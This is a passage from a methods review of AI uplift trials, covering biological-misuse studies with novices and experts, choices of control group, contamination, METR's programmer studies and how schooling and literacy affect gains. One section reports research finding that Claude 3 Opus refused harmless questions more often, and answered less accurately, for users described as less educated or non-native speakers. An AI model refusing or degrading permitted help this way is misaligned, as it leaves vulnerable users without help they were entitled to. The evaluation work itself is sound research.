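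The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, 27 people in the chatbot group were using the wrong materials and another four were using the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve did, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original coding.

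The 41% describes only the chatbot group, so it isn't an uplift figure. Not everyone who chose the wrong materials would have succeeded with the right ones, since the people who chose well may also have been better with their hands. But much of the failure happened before manual skill mattered, at a stage where the chatbots' wrong advice could mislead people. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models make fewer such mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Novices write more of those questions than experts do, so the improvement may matter most to the people with the least training.

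Romero-Severson and colleagues provide a little more evidence about hand skills. Their ten participants had never done laboratory biology. Five had internet access, and the other five had both internet access and ChatGPT. One person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group finished the procedure on the first attempt, and the totals after two attempts were three and four. That final difference of one person is too small to show whether ChatGPT helped. But most of the participants completed a real procedure within two attempts, three of them without AI, although a specialist stepped in when participants got stuck.

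The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift. Hong and colleagues' task was too hard. It is difficult to predict what novices can do unaided, and experts had disagreed about it. METR therefore counts learning this as one of the main benefits of the larger trial.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. This is a judgement by SecureBio scientists based on their own laboratory experience, and no trial has tested it directly. Together with the written tests and the notebooks, it makes Amazon's claim about untrained people look too strong. Untrained people can gain a great deal on written tasks, and some can carry out basic laboratory work. It is still unknown whether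 the gains would last through a whole project, and the compounding argument gives some reason to doubt it.

### Whether experts inflate the result

Gupta and colleagues limit how much expertise participants can have, partly because they take the policy question to be about people who could not already mount an attack. They also argue that experts would inflate the measured effect, but this argument fails when the study has a control group, because existing skill raises the scores of both groups.

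Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 20% among novices and from 80% to 85% among experts (invented numbers). A study of novices would find an uplift of 10 points. If experts make up half of both the group with AI and the group without it, success is 52.5% with AI and 45% without, an uplift of 7.5 points. Including experts would raise the average uplift only if they gained more than novices, and the higher figure would then be correct for the people in the study.

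Existing skill can also inflate a result if randomization happens to put more experts in the AI group, which matters most in small trials. With five people per group, replacing one novice in the AI group with an expert would raise the group's expected success rate from 20% to 33%. Researchers can prevent this by randomizing experts and novices separately.

Parts of Amazon's framework use no comparison group. Besides material uplift, it measures whether AI-assisted work reaches an expert standard of instruction and whether the plans' estimated chance of success passes a fixed threshold. Experts would raise both figures even if the model didn't help them. The worry about including experts is therefore justified for these criteria, although a control group would address it better than excluding them. The published results have the same problem. The model met the expert-instruction criterion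 in all four domains, with 19% to 69% of ratings at expert level, but only one domain showed material uplift.

Amazon's maximum also seems too low. A specialist may well be able to plan an attack unaided, but it is hard to believe that everyone with a new bachelor's degree in biology could, and Amazon's rules would have admitted these graduates as non-experts a few weeks earlier. If uplift peaks among people of middling skill, as the simple model of reaching, understanding and acting predicts, the people just above the maximum may gain the most.

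### Novices or experts

Critics of novice trials argue that expert uplift matters more. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial finds that novices can finish a dangerous task, people with more training may have been getting useful help for years. The critics also point out that several past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

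Hong and colleagues support part of this argument, suggesting that their novices may have lacked the knowledge to spot incorrect answers or ask the right follow-up questions. There is little direct evidence on who gains more. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students on written tasks. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

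One argument for studying novices is that developers' safety thresholds mostly concern people whom a model newly enables to cause harm. Giving a little help to a virologist who could already do the work does not add an attacker. Novices also far outnumber virologists, so they may account for more of the added risk even if each one is much less likely to succeed.

This reply justifies leaving out people who could already succeed, but most trained people are not in that position. Somebody may know one part of a project well and be stuck on another, and a chatbot that fills the gap newly enables them, just as it would a beginner. Amazon's maximum excludes this person along with the specialist. So the two sides disagree partly about how many people with some training are one or two gaps short of being able to do harm. A trial that recruited graduates and recorded what they could do unaided would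 help to settle this.

METR wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift now. It says the Active Site trial directly addresses only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work. It expects expert studies to be much harder because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and research on dangerous topics needs closer oversight.

Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, which makes it harder to form two similar groups. One solution is to give each expert two equally difficult tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare their results, with half of the experts starting with AI. In Amazon's first group, everyone started without AI and then revised the same plan, so it did not follow this design. The two-task design can make the AI look less useful than it is, because an expert who learns something from the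 AI in the first task will still know it in the second.

### Motivation, time and equipment

Even a participant with the same training as an attacker may not behave like an attacker. Amazon gave each participant a one-page profile of an invented attacker and asked them to plan from that point of view. A profile may help people imagine a motive, but it cannot give them an attacker's persistence. Participants had six hours on the first day, while a real attacker might have months. Amazon told its expert graders to make allowances for this, so a short plan that covered all the steps could get a high score.

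Payment can provide some motivation. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, most of the people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers saw the lack of a bonus as a safeguard against cheating, but it also gave people less reason to persist with hard questions. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that payment can attract people who care mainly about the money, and must not be high enough to be coercive.

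METR thinks trials could understate AI's effect in the world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other people may later build better tools around the same model. It also says nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the effect. Success was easier in the Active Site trial than it would be outside, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. These advantages raised both groups' success rates, so they could either enlarge or shrink the difference between them.

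### People these studies never tested

None of the four studies deliberately recruited people without a college education. Hong and colleagues had 22 participants whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, and nobody who reported less. Amazon's nuclear group was open to people who had never taken a college course, but Amazon looked for them through the same professors, mailing lists and social media it used to find everyone else. The studies give no results for people who read poorly, cannot work in English or have never used the internet.

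Experts in these four studies graded plans, helped people who were stuck, or answered test questions without AI. None used the AI as a participant. Participants also worked alone, so the results don't cover groups whose members have different skills.

For weapons that require laboratory work, leaving out people with little schooling may not change the risk estimate much, because few of them are likely to get as far as laboratory work. This is a guess, and it is weaker for misuse that takes less skill, such as fraud. Hong and colleagues required English partly so that participants could follow written safety rules. To admit weak readers to a laboratory trial, researchers would first need another way to keep them safe.

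## Choosing what participants without AI may use

After recruiting participants, researchers have to decide what the group without the AI may use. The same people can show a large gain or a loss depending on that choice. Suppose a new chatbot helps people challenge a wrong electricity bill. The invented figures below are for two kinds of people: those who already use an older chatbot every day, and those who seldom search the web and would usually ask a relative. With the new chatbot, 60% of the daily chatbot users succeed and 40% of the others do.

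| What the control group may use | Daily chatbot users: success | Uplift in points | People who seldom search: success | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 45 | 5% | 35 |
| Whatever they normally use | 50% | 10 | 10% | 30 |
| Search with AI blocked | 30% | 30 | 20% | 20 |
| Search with AI answers | 45% | 15 | 25% | 15 |
| An earlier chatbot | 50% | 10 | 30% | 10 |
| A human adviser | 65% | −5 | 50% | −10 |

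If the control group gets search with AI blocked, the daily users seem to gain more from the new chatbot than the people who seldom search. If the control group instead gets what each person would have used without the new chatbot, the people who seldom search gain three times as much as the daily users.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers whose control conditions varied widely. These researchers said the right control condition depends on the research question and on the threshold that matters for the decision, and they suggested consulting the people who will use the result.

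### Nothing, or the usual tools

A control group with no help at all shows how much the AI adds for someone who has no other source of help. Few people are in that position, though one might be a health worker who has a chatbot stored on a phone but no signal and no colleague nearby. For almost everyone else, this control overstates the uplift, because the measured difference includes help that a leaflet or a web search would have given.

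When researchers let the control group use whatever they normally would, the study measures what would change if those people got the AI, which is usually what a school or an aid programme wants to know. Paskov and colleagues report that language models rarely replace a single older tool, because people add them to the tools they already have. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

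Letting control participants use their usual tools can make trials hard to compare, because those tools differ between people and change from year to year. If half the control group already uses a chatbot, the measured uplift will be small, and a careless reader may conclude that chatbots don't help. A supervised trial can also unintentionally remove some of the usual help, since participants in a test room can't phone a relative who knows about electricity bills.

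A phased release lets researchers compare people with and without AI outside a test room. Companies often give a new product to some customers before others, and those still waiting carry on as usual. One interviewee called this an underused and fairly cheap source of evidence. The comparison works only if who gets the product first depends on something unrelated to the customers' skill or enthusiasm, such as server capacity.

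### Search with and without AI

Blocking AI but leaving the rest of the internet open shows what a chatbot adds beyond what people can already do with the web. This comparison suits studies of people who search often and don't use AI. It also suits misuse studies whose threshold compares a model with information already online. Hong and colleagues chose it for their laboratory trial.

For habitual AI users, though, it is an artificial condition. They lose their normal tool and may be out of practice at searching. They also know that the other group has something better, because researchers can't hide from people whether they are using a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues warn that results can therefore reflect what participants expect of AI as well as what it can do. Someone who expects to do badly without AI may not try very hard. These effects lower the control group's results and make the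 uplift look larger than the difference the new model would make for these people in everyday use.

The same condition gives people who seldom search more help than they usually have. A trial may give them a working computer, free data, several quiet hours and a reason to keep looking. They may have none of these at home. Many teachers in Sierra Leone, for example, can't afford enough mobile data to search much. The control group then does better than it would outside the trial, so the measured uplift is too small.

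Search engines now often show AI-written answers at the top of the results page. If the control group can see these answers, the trial measures what a separate chatbot adds to ordinary search, which is a realistic comparison for most people who search. But if the built-in answers give participants most of the help a chatbot would, the trial will find little uplift even though AI helped both groups. The search company can also change the answers during the trial, which would change the control condition. Researchers can't prevent this, but they can save the pages that participants saw.

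### An earlier model or a human adviser

Giving the control group an earlier AI model shows what a new release adds. This comparison is useful for people who would otherwise keep using the old model and for companies deciding whether to release the new one. It doesn't measure how much AI helps in total, and a poor choice of older model can make almost any new one look good. Researchers also need the old model to stay available and unchanged. One team told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that they could no longer get the earlier version.

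A human adviser is the right comparison when people have one, or when an agency is choosing whether to pay for advisers or a chatbot. In the example, both groups do worse with the chatbot than with an adviser, so an agency that replaced its advisers with chatbots would do harm. For someone who has no adviser, the same negative figure is misleading, because the chatbot would be a large improvement. Advisers also vary in skill, and an adviser in a trial is probably available at once, while people outside it may wait weeks. Researchers should therefore report who the advisers were and how much of their time each participant had.

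### When the control group uses AI anyway

*Contamination* happens when people in the control group use tools that the rules forbid. Whether AI use counts as contamination depends on the control condition. A person who reads an AI answer on a search page breaks the rules if the trial forbids AI, but not if the trial allows ordinary search.

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, where people in the control group probably can't get the drug. In an uplift study, anyone in the control group who has a phone can get a chatbot. *Spillover* is a related problem, in which people with AI pass on what they have learned to people without it. Both problems get worse in long, realistic trials, especially when the participants are classmates or colleagues.

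Contamination usually pulls the estimate towards zero. Suppose a chatbot raises success by 20 points, everyone in the AI group uses it, and a quarter of the control group secretly does too. The gap between the groups shrinks to 0.75 × 20 = 15 points. If the researchers know how many people broke the rules, they can correct for this as they would for low take-up, by dividing 15 by 0.75. This correction assumes that the rule-breakers gained as much as everyone else.

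It is hard to find out how many participants in the group without AI used it anyway. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested monitoring AI use, lending out restricted laptops, blocking sites on the network, and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. They also suggested scheduling the groups at different times to keep them apart. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomizing whole clusters, such as classes, where people are likely to share what they learn. This reduces spillover between the groups but leaves fewer independent units to compare, as in the Maryland trial with its 30 instructors.

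Some interviewees would remove control participants who broke the rules by using a chatbot, but this can create a new bias. If those participants were the ones struggling most, removing them raises the control group's average, while equally weak participants stay in the AI group. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and also report the result with the rule-breakers excluded.

### People who refuse to work without AI

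People can also avoid an AI-free control condition by declining to join the study. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how this undermined METR's research on programmers.

METR's first study used data from February to June 2025 and found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In August 2025 METR began a second study with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The study collected more than 800 tasks.

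This time AI seemed to save time. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR distrusts the figures mainly because of which developers and tasks were left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

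Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI would cut the time by 10% on seven of them and by 90% on the other three, an average saving of 34%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the study finds a saving of 10%. This can happen even when the random assignment is flawless, because the other three tasks were never assigned.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest tasks, the remaining ones will make work without AI look faster than it is, which again understates AI's benefit.

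METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That seems likely, but it assumes that the people and tasks missing from the study would have gained more than those in it. The developers expected this, but METR's earlier study had shown that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people probably stayed away because of the pay rather than attachment to AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason people stayed away.

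Any trial that recruits habitual AI users and has an AI-free control group may disproportionately attract those who depend on AI least, because they are likely to be the most willing to give it up for a few weeks.

METR has considered running a shorter and better-paid experiment, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from picking tasks to suit the condition, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect. Other options are to give everyone the same task or to rely more on surveys and records of ordinary work.

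### Comparing two models

A trial that gives everyone some AI has less trouble with refusals. METR reported a pilot of this kind in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. Because the task was fixed, participants could not hold back the jobs that suited AI best.

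People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This figure compares the human hours needed to reach the same result, not how fast their scripts ran. It is uncertain because it comes from a pilot on a single programming task, and METR published it as a research note, which goes through less review than its main research.

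The 1.8 is the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, so the total benefit of AI could be much larger. If Opus 4.6 made people three times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 5.4 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the total speedup would be 1.8. The pilot's results are consistent with either case.

Another comparison of two models found almost no difference. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US government order made Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and many developers went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 other developers. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes merged (accepted into a project) within a week by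 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Across five other model upgrades in 2026, merged changes per week rose by 2.4%, which Hua could not distinguish from no change.

The article compares this with a Microsoft study in which developers who started using coding agents merged about 24% more changes than they otherwise would have. The two studies cover different people and neither randomized them, but one would expect this contrast if most of the gain comes from having any agent at all. A study that uses an earlier model as the control does not measure that gain.

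Hua's finding doesn't contradict METR's. METR's participants could keep improving their script, so a better model could still help. Hua suggests that developers may have given their agents tasks the older model could already do, which would produce a ceiling effect. Merging is also a weak measure of quality, since the person who proposed the change accepted it in about 95% of cases.

### Fixed and moving baselines

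Using an older model as the control causes a larger problem when researchers repeat the study for each new release. Suppose 10% of people could do a task with the tools of 2021, and each of five later models adds 8 percentage points. A *moving baseline*, which compares each model with the one before it, shows a gain of 8 points every time. A *fixed baseline*, which compares every model with the tools of 2021, shows gains of 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 points.

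An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem, after the frog that doesn't notice slowly warming water. Each step looks minor, so nobody reacts to the total. Amazon's method treats uplift over web search as material from 10 points. If a company instead applied that threshold to each model's gain over the previous one, no model in this example would reach it, even as success rose from 10% to 50%.

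A fixed baseline measures the total uplift. OpenAI's safety framework uses one, the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline can make a single release look responsible for the gains from earlier releases too. If the fifth company withdrew its model, people would go back to the fourth company's, and success would fall by 8 points, not the 40 measured against the fixed baseline.

A fixed baseline is also hard to measure once the date has passed. Blocking AI in a 2026 trial doesn't recreate 2021, because people may have lost skills they no longer practise and the web has changed. Researchers can use results recorded at the time, but then the participants differ too. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that even if the same people repeated a study six months later, the results would be hard to compare because the participants would have become more used to AI.

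AI also changes which tasks people do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR separates uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ greatly. For example, a programmer with AI may write dozens of small tools that would not have been worth the effort before. Even if AI makes each one ten times as quick to write, the programmer's output has not become ten times as valuable.

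Anthropic, for example, said that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher there can do. An eightfold rise in code over a fixed baseline is compatible with a much smaller, though still large, rise in productivity.

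A trial can measure both the latest step and a larger part of the total if it has three groups, using AI-blocked search, an earlier model and the new model. In percentage points, the two steps add up:

new model − search = (new model − earlier model) + (earlier model − search)

The search group would still be artificial for habitual AI users, and some might refuse to join it. A third group would also reduce precision. In a trial of 110 people, each group would have about 37 instead of 55, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would rise from about half a standard deviation to about two-thirds.

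### Finding out what people use

Researchers often assume that they know what participants would do without the AI. They can check before the trial, using people from the target population:

1. **Ask about the last time.** "What did you do the last time your bill was wrong?" is easier to answer accurately than "What tools do you use?" The interviewer should ask aloud if some people read poorly. METR (2026) asked technical workers how long they had used AI tools, what they spent on them, and how much money they would want in return for giving them up. The last question could also warn researchers how many people would refuse an AI-free control condition. Surveys are better for learning which tools people use than how much the tools help. The 349 workers in METR's survey put the change in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR itself gives reasons to doubt that the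 effect is so large.

2. **Watch some of them do the task.** They should use their own phones and be free to ring whomever they like. Observation can reveal habits that people don't report, such as reading the AI answer above the search results without thinking of it as AI.

3. **Check usage logs, with permission.** Logs show how often people search or use a chatbot, and which version they have. They miss phone calls and conversations, and on a shared phone they may mix several people's habits.

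4. **Write the control condition from the findings.** If 60% use a chatbot and 40% ask relatives, a trial of real-world benefit can let each person do what they normally do and report the two groups separately. If the decision calls for a different control, such as AI-blocked search, the survey at least shows how far that is from normal life.

5. **Ask again when the trial ends.** Both groups should say what they used, under an amnesty if the rules restricted them. In a trial that lasts months, the control group's usual tools may no longer be the ones that the first survey found.

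## Testing users with little schooling or weak reading

Schooling, reading ability, skill at the task and AI literacy (skill in using AI tools) are different things, and the effect of AI can depend on which of them a person lacks. But researchers who study whether AI helps disadvantaged people often group participants by whatever is easiest to record, such as their highest qualification or past results at work.

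### Why schooling is a poor stand-in for reading

A person's schooling doesn't always match their reading ability. A carpenter who left school at 12 may read a newspaper every day, while someone with a secondary certificate may be unable to follow a tenancy agreement. Neither schooling nor reading ability determines whether someone is excellent at repairing roofs or new to chatbots.

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, estimates that 739 million young people and adults lacked basic literacy skills in 2024. Many more can read only a little. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tests adults directly in its Survey of Adult Skills. In 2023, an average of 26% of adults in the participating OECD countries scored at level 1 or below in literacy, which means they could at best understand short texts in which the information is easy to find. School is compulsory in these countries,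 so years of schooling are a poor way to identify these adults.

Treating schooling as a measure of reading ability can distort an uplift estimate, because people with little schooling differ in how well they read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant that gives written answers raises success by 30 points among good readers and by 5 points among poor readers. In a population with little schooling where half read well, the average uplift is 17.5 points. But if the study runs on a website with written instructions, most of the poor readers will not get past the sign-up form, and the researchers will report a figure close to 30. In a district where four in five people with little schooling read poorly, the average uplift is 10 points.

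### A business task in Argentina

The most direct evidence on schooling comes from an experiment by Cruces and colleagues. They recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies in late 2025 and randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant. Everyone worked in a web browser on a personal computer. Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to study a report with text, a figure and a table, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution.

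An AI model marked the replies, weighting content two-thirds and writing one-third. Two economics students marked a tenth of the replies by hand, and the correlation between their marks and the model's was above 0.9.

| Outcome | Less educated: without AI → with AI | More educated: without AI → with AI | Gap: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (SD) | 0 → 1.242 | 0.548 → 1.382 | 0.548 → 0.139 |
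| Found the cause of the problem | 49.5% → 84.1% | 64.7% → 88.1% | 15.2 → 4.0 points |
| Follow-up test, with no AI for anyone (SD) | 0 → 0.171 | 0.300 → 0.371 | 0.300 → 0.200 |

Scores are measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores of less educated participants without AI, whose average is set to zero. AI raised the overall score by 1.242 SD for less educated participants and by 0.834 SD for more educated ones, closing about three-quarters of the gap between the two groups. The remaining gap of 0.139 SD is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Less educated participants with AI also scored much higher than more educated participants without it.

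The less educated also gained more in finding the cause of the problem, on all three measures. AI raised their success rate by 34.6 percentage points, against 23.4 for the more educated, and multiplied it by 1.70, against 1.36. The effects are nearly equal when measured by failures, which AI cut by 69% among the less educated and by 66% among the more educated.

Everyone in the "less educated" group had finished secondary school, used a computer and could manage a task built around a written report. About two-thirds had used AI before, and 36% had started a university or college course without getting halfway. The more educated group had completed more than half of such a course. The experiment therefore doesn't test anyone who left education after primary school or who would struggle to read the email.

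The researchers told participants not to use outside sources. Comparing against a control group that was meant to have no help probably overstates the gain for people with a search engine or a chatbot at home. The researchers estimate that 13% of the control group used AI anyway. Among people offered the assistant, 81% of the less educated and 86% of the more educated used it. After allowing for AI use in the control group, the offer raised AI use by about 70 percentage points in both education groups. Dividing the effect of the offer by that increase gives an effect of using AI of roughly 1.8 SD for the less educated and 1.2 SD for the more educated, so unequal take-up doesn't explain the difference in gains.

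### What made the task easy to hand over

Three features of the Argentine task helped people who were weak at reading or writing reports. The researchers had loaded the report into the assistant beforehand, so participants didn't have to describe the problem to it. Participants also got a short tutorial. And the finished product was text, which is what a chatbot produces.

Among those who used the assistant, about 67% asked it to draft the reply, and 64% of the final replies contained a full copy of AI-written text. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to copy this way. Both education groups sent about three messages on average, but more educated users gave more detailed instructions and were more likely to work through the task in an organised way. Cruces and colleagues think this helps explain why the gap did not close completely.

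To test understanding, the researchers took the assistant away and immediately asked everyone about the problem they had just worked on. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than less educated people who had worked without it, but 0.200 SD lower than more educated people who had also used AI.

On the follow-up test, taken without AI, the gap was 0.200 SD among people who had used the assistant and 0.300 SD among those who had never had it, a difference that could easily be chance. The 0.139 SD gap measured with AI comes from a different test, so it can't be compared with the 0.200 to show that the gap grew once the AI was gone. AI nearly equalised the replies people submitted, but its effect on the gap in what they could explain afterwards remains uncertain.

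Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent longer than average on the task scored 0.732 SD on the follow-up test, compared with 0.065 SD for those who spent less time. Participants chose how long to spend, so the difference may partly reflect motivation. The test came straight after the task, so it did not measure what people remembered a month later.

More schooling doesn't help on every task. Cruces and colleagues mention unpublished work by Haslberger and colleagues with a representative sample of working-age people in the UK. Performance without AI did not differ by education in that sample, so there is no schooling gap for AI to close on tasks like those.

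### When users have to choose among suggestions

The field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs had almost the opposite result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small business owners in 2023 for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Half could ask a GPT-4 business adviser questions over WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. The researchers could not detect any effect on revenue and profit across all 640 owners. But they found that the adviser lowered performance by nearly 10% among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median. Owners who had been doing better may have gained over 15%, although the evidence for this gain is weaker than for the loss.

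Otis and colleagues have changed their minds about the cause. In a February 2024 draft, they suggested that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, they conclude that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but carried out different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article about the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives examples. Weaker owners tended to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which often cost them more than it brought in. A stronger owner with an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and another with a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

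Suppose a chatbot makes five suggestions that would change a business's profits by +15%, +5%, 0, −5% and −15% (invented numbers). An owner who picks the best one gains 15%, and an owner who picks at random gains nothing on average. An owner who picks the most familiar idea, in this case a price cut, loses 15%. All three received the same advice, so researchers who graded only the chatbot's answers would miss the difference in results.

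This explanation is plausible, and it would account for why the Argentine and Kenyan results differ. In Argentina, almost any competent draft was worth submitting. In Kenya, owners had to decide which suggestions suited their business and then put them into practice. But the trials also differed in other ways:

- Cruces and colleagues marked a reply written within the hour, while Otis and colleagues tracked revenue and profit over months.
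- The Argentine participants had a newer model.
- The Argentine control group had no help, and the Kenyan one had a business guide.
- Cruces and colleagues divided people by schooling, and Otis and colleagues divided them by business performance.

A cleaner test would have the same people use the same assistant on two tasks, one with a single right answer and one that requires choosing among suggestions.

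The Kenyan result isn't evidence about weak readers either. According to Otis and colleagues, 53% of the owners had completed college and only 10% had never started it. As a group, they had more formal education than the less educated participants in Argentina. It is also unclear how new the owners were to AI. According to the study's appendix, 36% used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial, but according to the MIT Sloan article, 80% had never used any generative AI tool. The researchers found no clear difference in the adviser's effect between weekly ChatGPT users and everyone else.

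Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used a chatbot, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

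Participants often left out important details when talking to a chatbot, and when it did mention the right condition, they did not always include it in their answer. In Argentina, the assistant already had the details and could write the answer itself. Bean and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Their participants were members of the general public who could read the scenarios. People who find reading and writing difficult would probably leave out more details and more of the chatbot's correct suggestions, though the trial did not set out to test them.

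### Skill in using AI

AI literacy may explain some of the differences that researchers attribute to schooling. For the field experiment in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly assigned 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools to use ChatGPT or to work without the internet, as in their examinations. Access to ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points on three tasks, roughly doubling performance. The gains were 26 to 31 points on the two tasks that went beyond what the apprentices had been taught.

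Apprentices who rated their own AI literacy above the median generally gained more. The difference came mainly from questions about using AI effectively, and much less from questions about how the technology works. Schooling before the apprenticeship made no systematic difference. But every participant was close to qualifying in a technical trade, so the group probably contained few weak readers. With such a narrow range of participants, the trial can't rule out an effect of schooling among adults in general.

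Some of the gain came from apprentices attempting tasks they would otherwise have left blank. Access to ChatGPT made them more likely to hand in a substantive answer on the tasks that were hardest without AI. This could matter for people with little schooling, who may not try to fill in an official form on their own. A study that scores only completed forms would miss this benefit.

A smaller trial found a similar pattern for AI skill. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to teach themselves about language models for three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 out of 1 on the exam, and the other group averaged 0.48.

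Students' skill in using AI affected how much they gained from ChatGPT, but their university grades and prior knowledge had no clear effect. Students who began with little knowledge of the subject gained more from ChatGPT only if they were good at using it. Beginners who also received a roadmap of the topics to study scored 0.45 on average, against 0.38 for beginners who used ChatGPT without one. The roadmap seemed to help most where AI skill was low, but neither roadmap result was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Making beginners study for an extra hour a day had no detectable effect.

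The paper on this trial lists AI skill among the things students rated for themselves, but later says the researchers inferred it from behaviour instead, so a reader can't tell what the most important variable measured. Uneven dropout may also have biased the result, since 20 people left the group without ChatGPT and 9 left the group with it. The trial would understate the benefit of ChatGPT if the least motivated students left the group without it, because those who remained would be unusually keen, and would overstate the benefit if the busiest and ablest left.

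In both trials, the researchers randomized access to AI but not AI literacy. People who are good with chatbots may also be more confident, more practised at writing or quicker to learn. Trials that teach the skill to some people and not others provide better evidence. Brosch and colleagues cite one by Mehmood and colleagues (2026), in which training people to use an AI tool increased both its adoption and its effect on productivity. If that holds for people with little schooling, an uplift study without training will underestimate what a programme with training could achieve.

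### Whether models answer some users worse

People may also gain less because the model gives them worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, adding short descriptions of invented users before the questions. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the user was described as having little education or limited English than when there was no description. On the science questions, the drops were smaller and often not significant.

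Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was described as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description. In some cases, it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions exaggerated real people, and few users introduce themselves with a biography. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations may gather similar information about its user.

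These models are old by 2026 standards, and later tests have mixed results. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and a LLaMA model never refused a set of harmless requests for advice, whatever the user's age, gender or nationality, but it didn't vary education. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found that GPT-4o answered drug-safety questions less accurately for users described as highly educated. None of these tests covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still give less educated users worse answers. Before a trial, a research team can easily check its own model by sending it the same questions with and without descriptions of the people the team plans to recruit.

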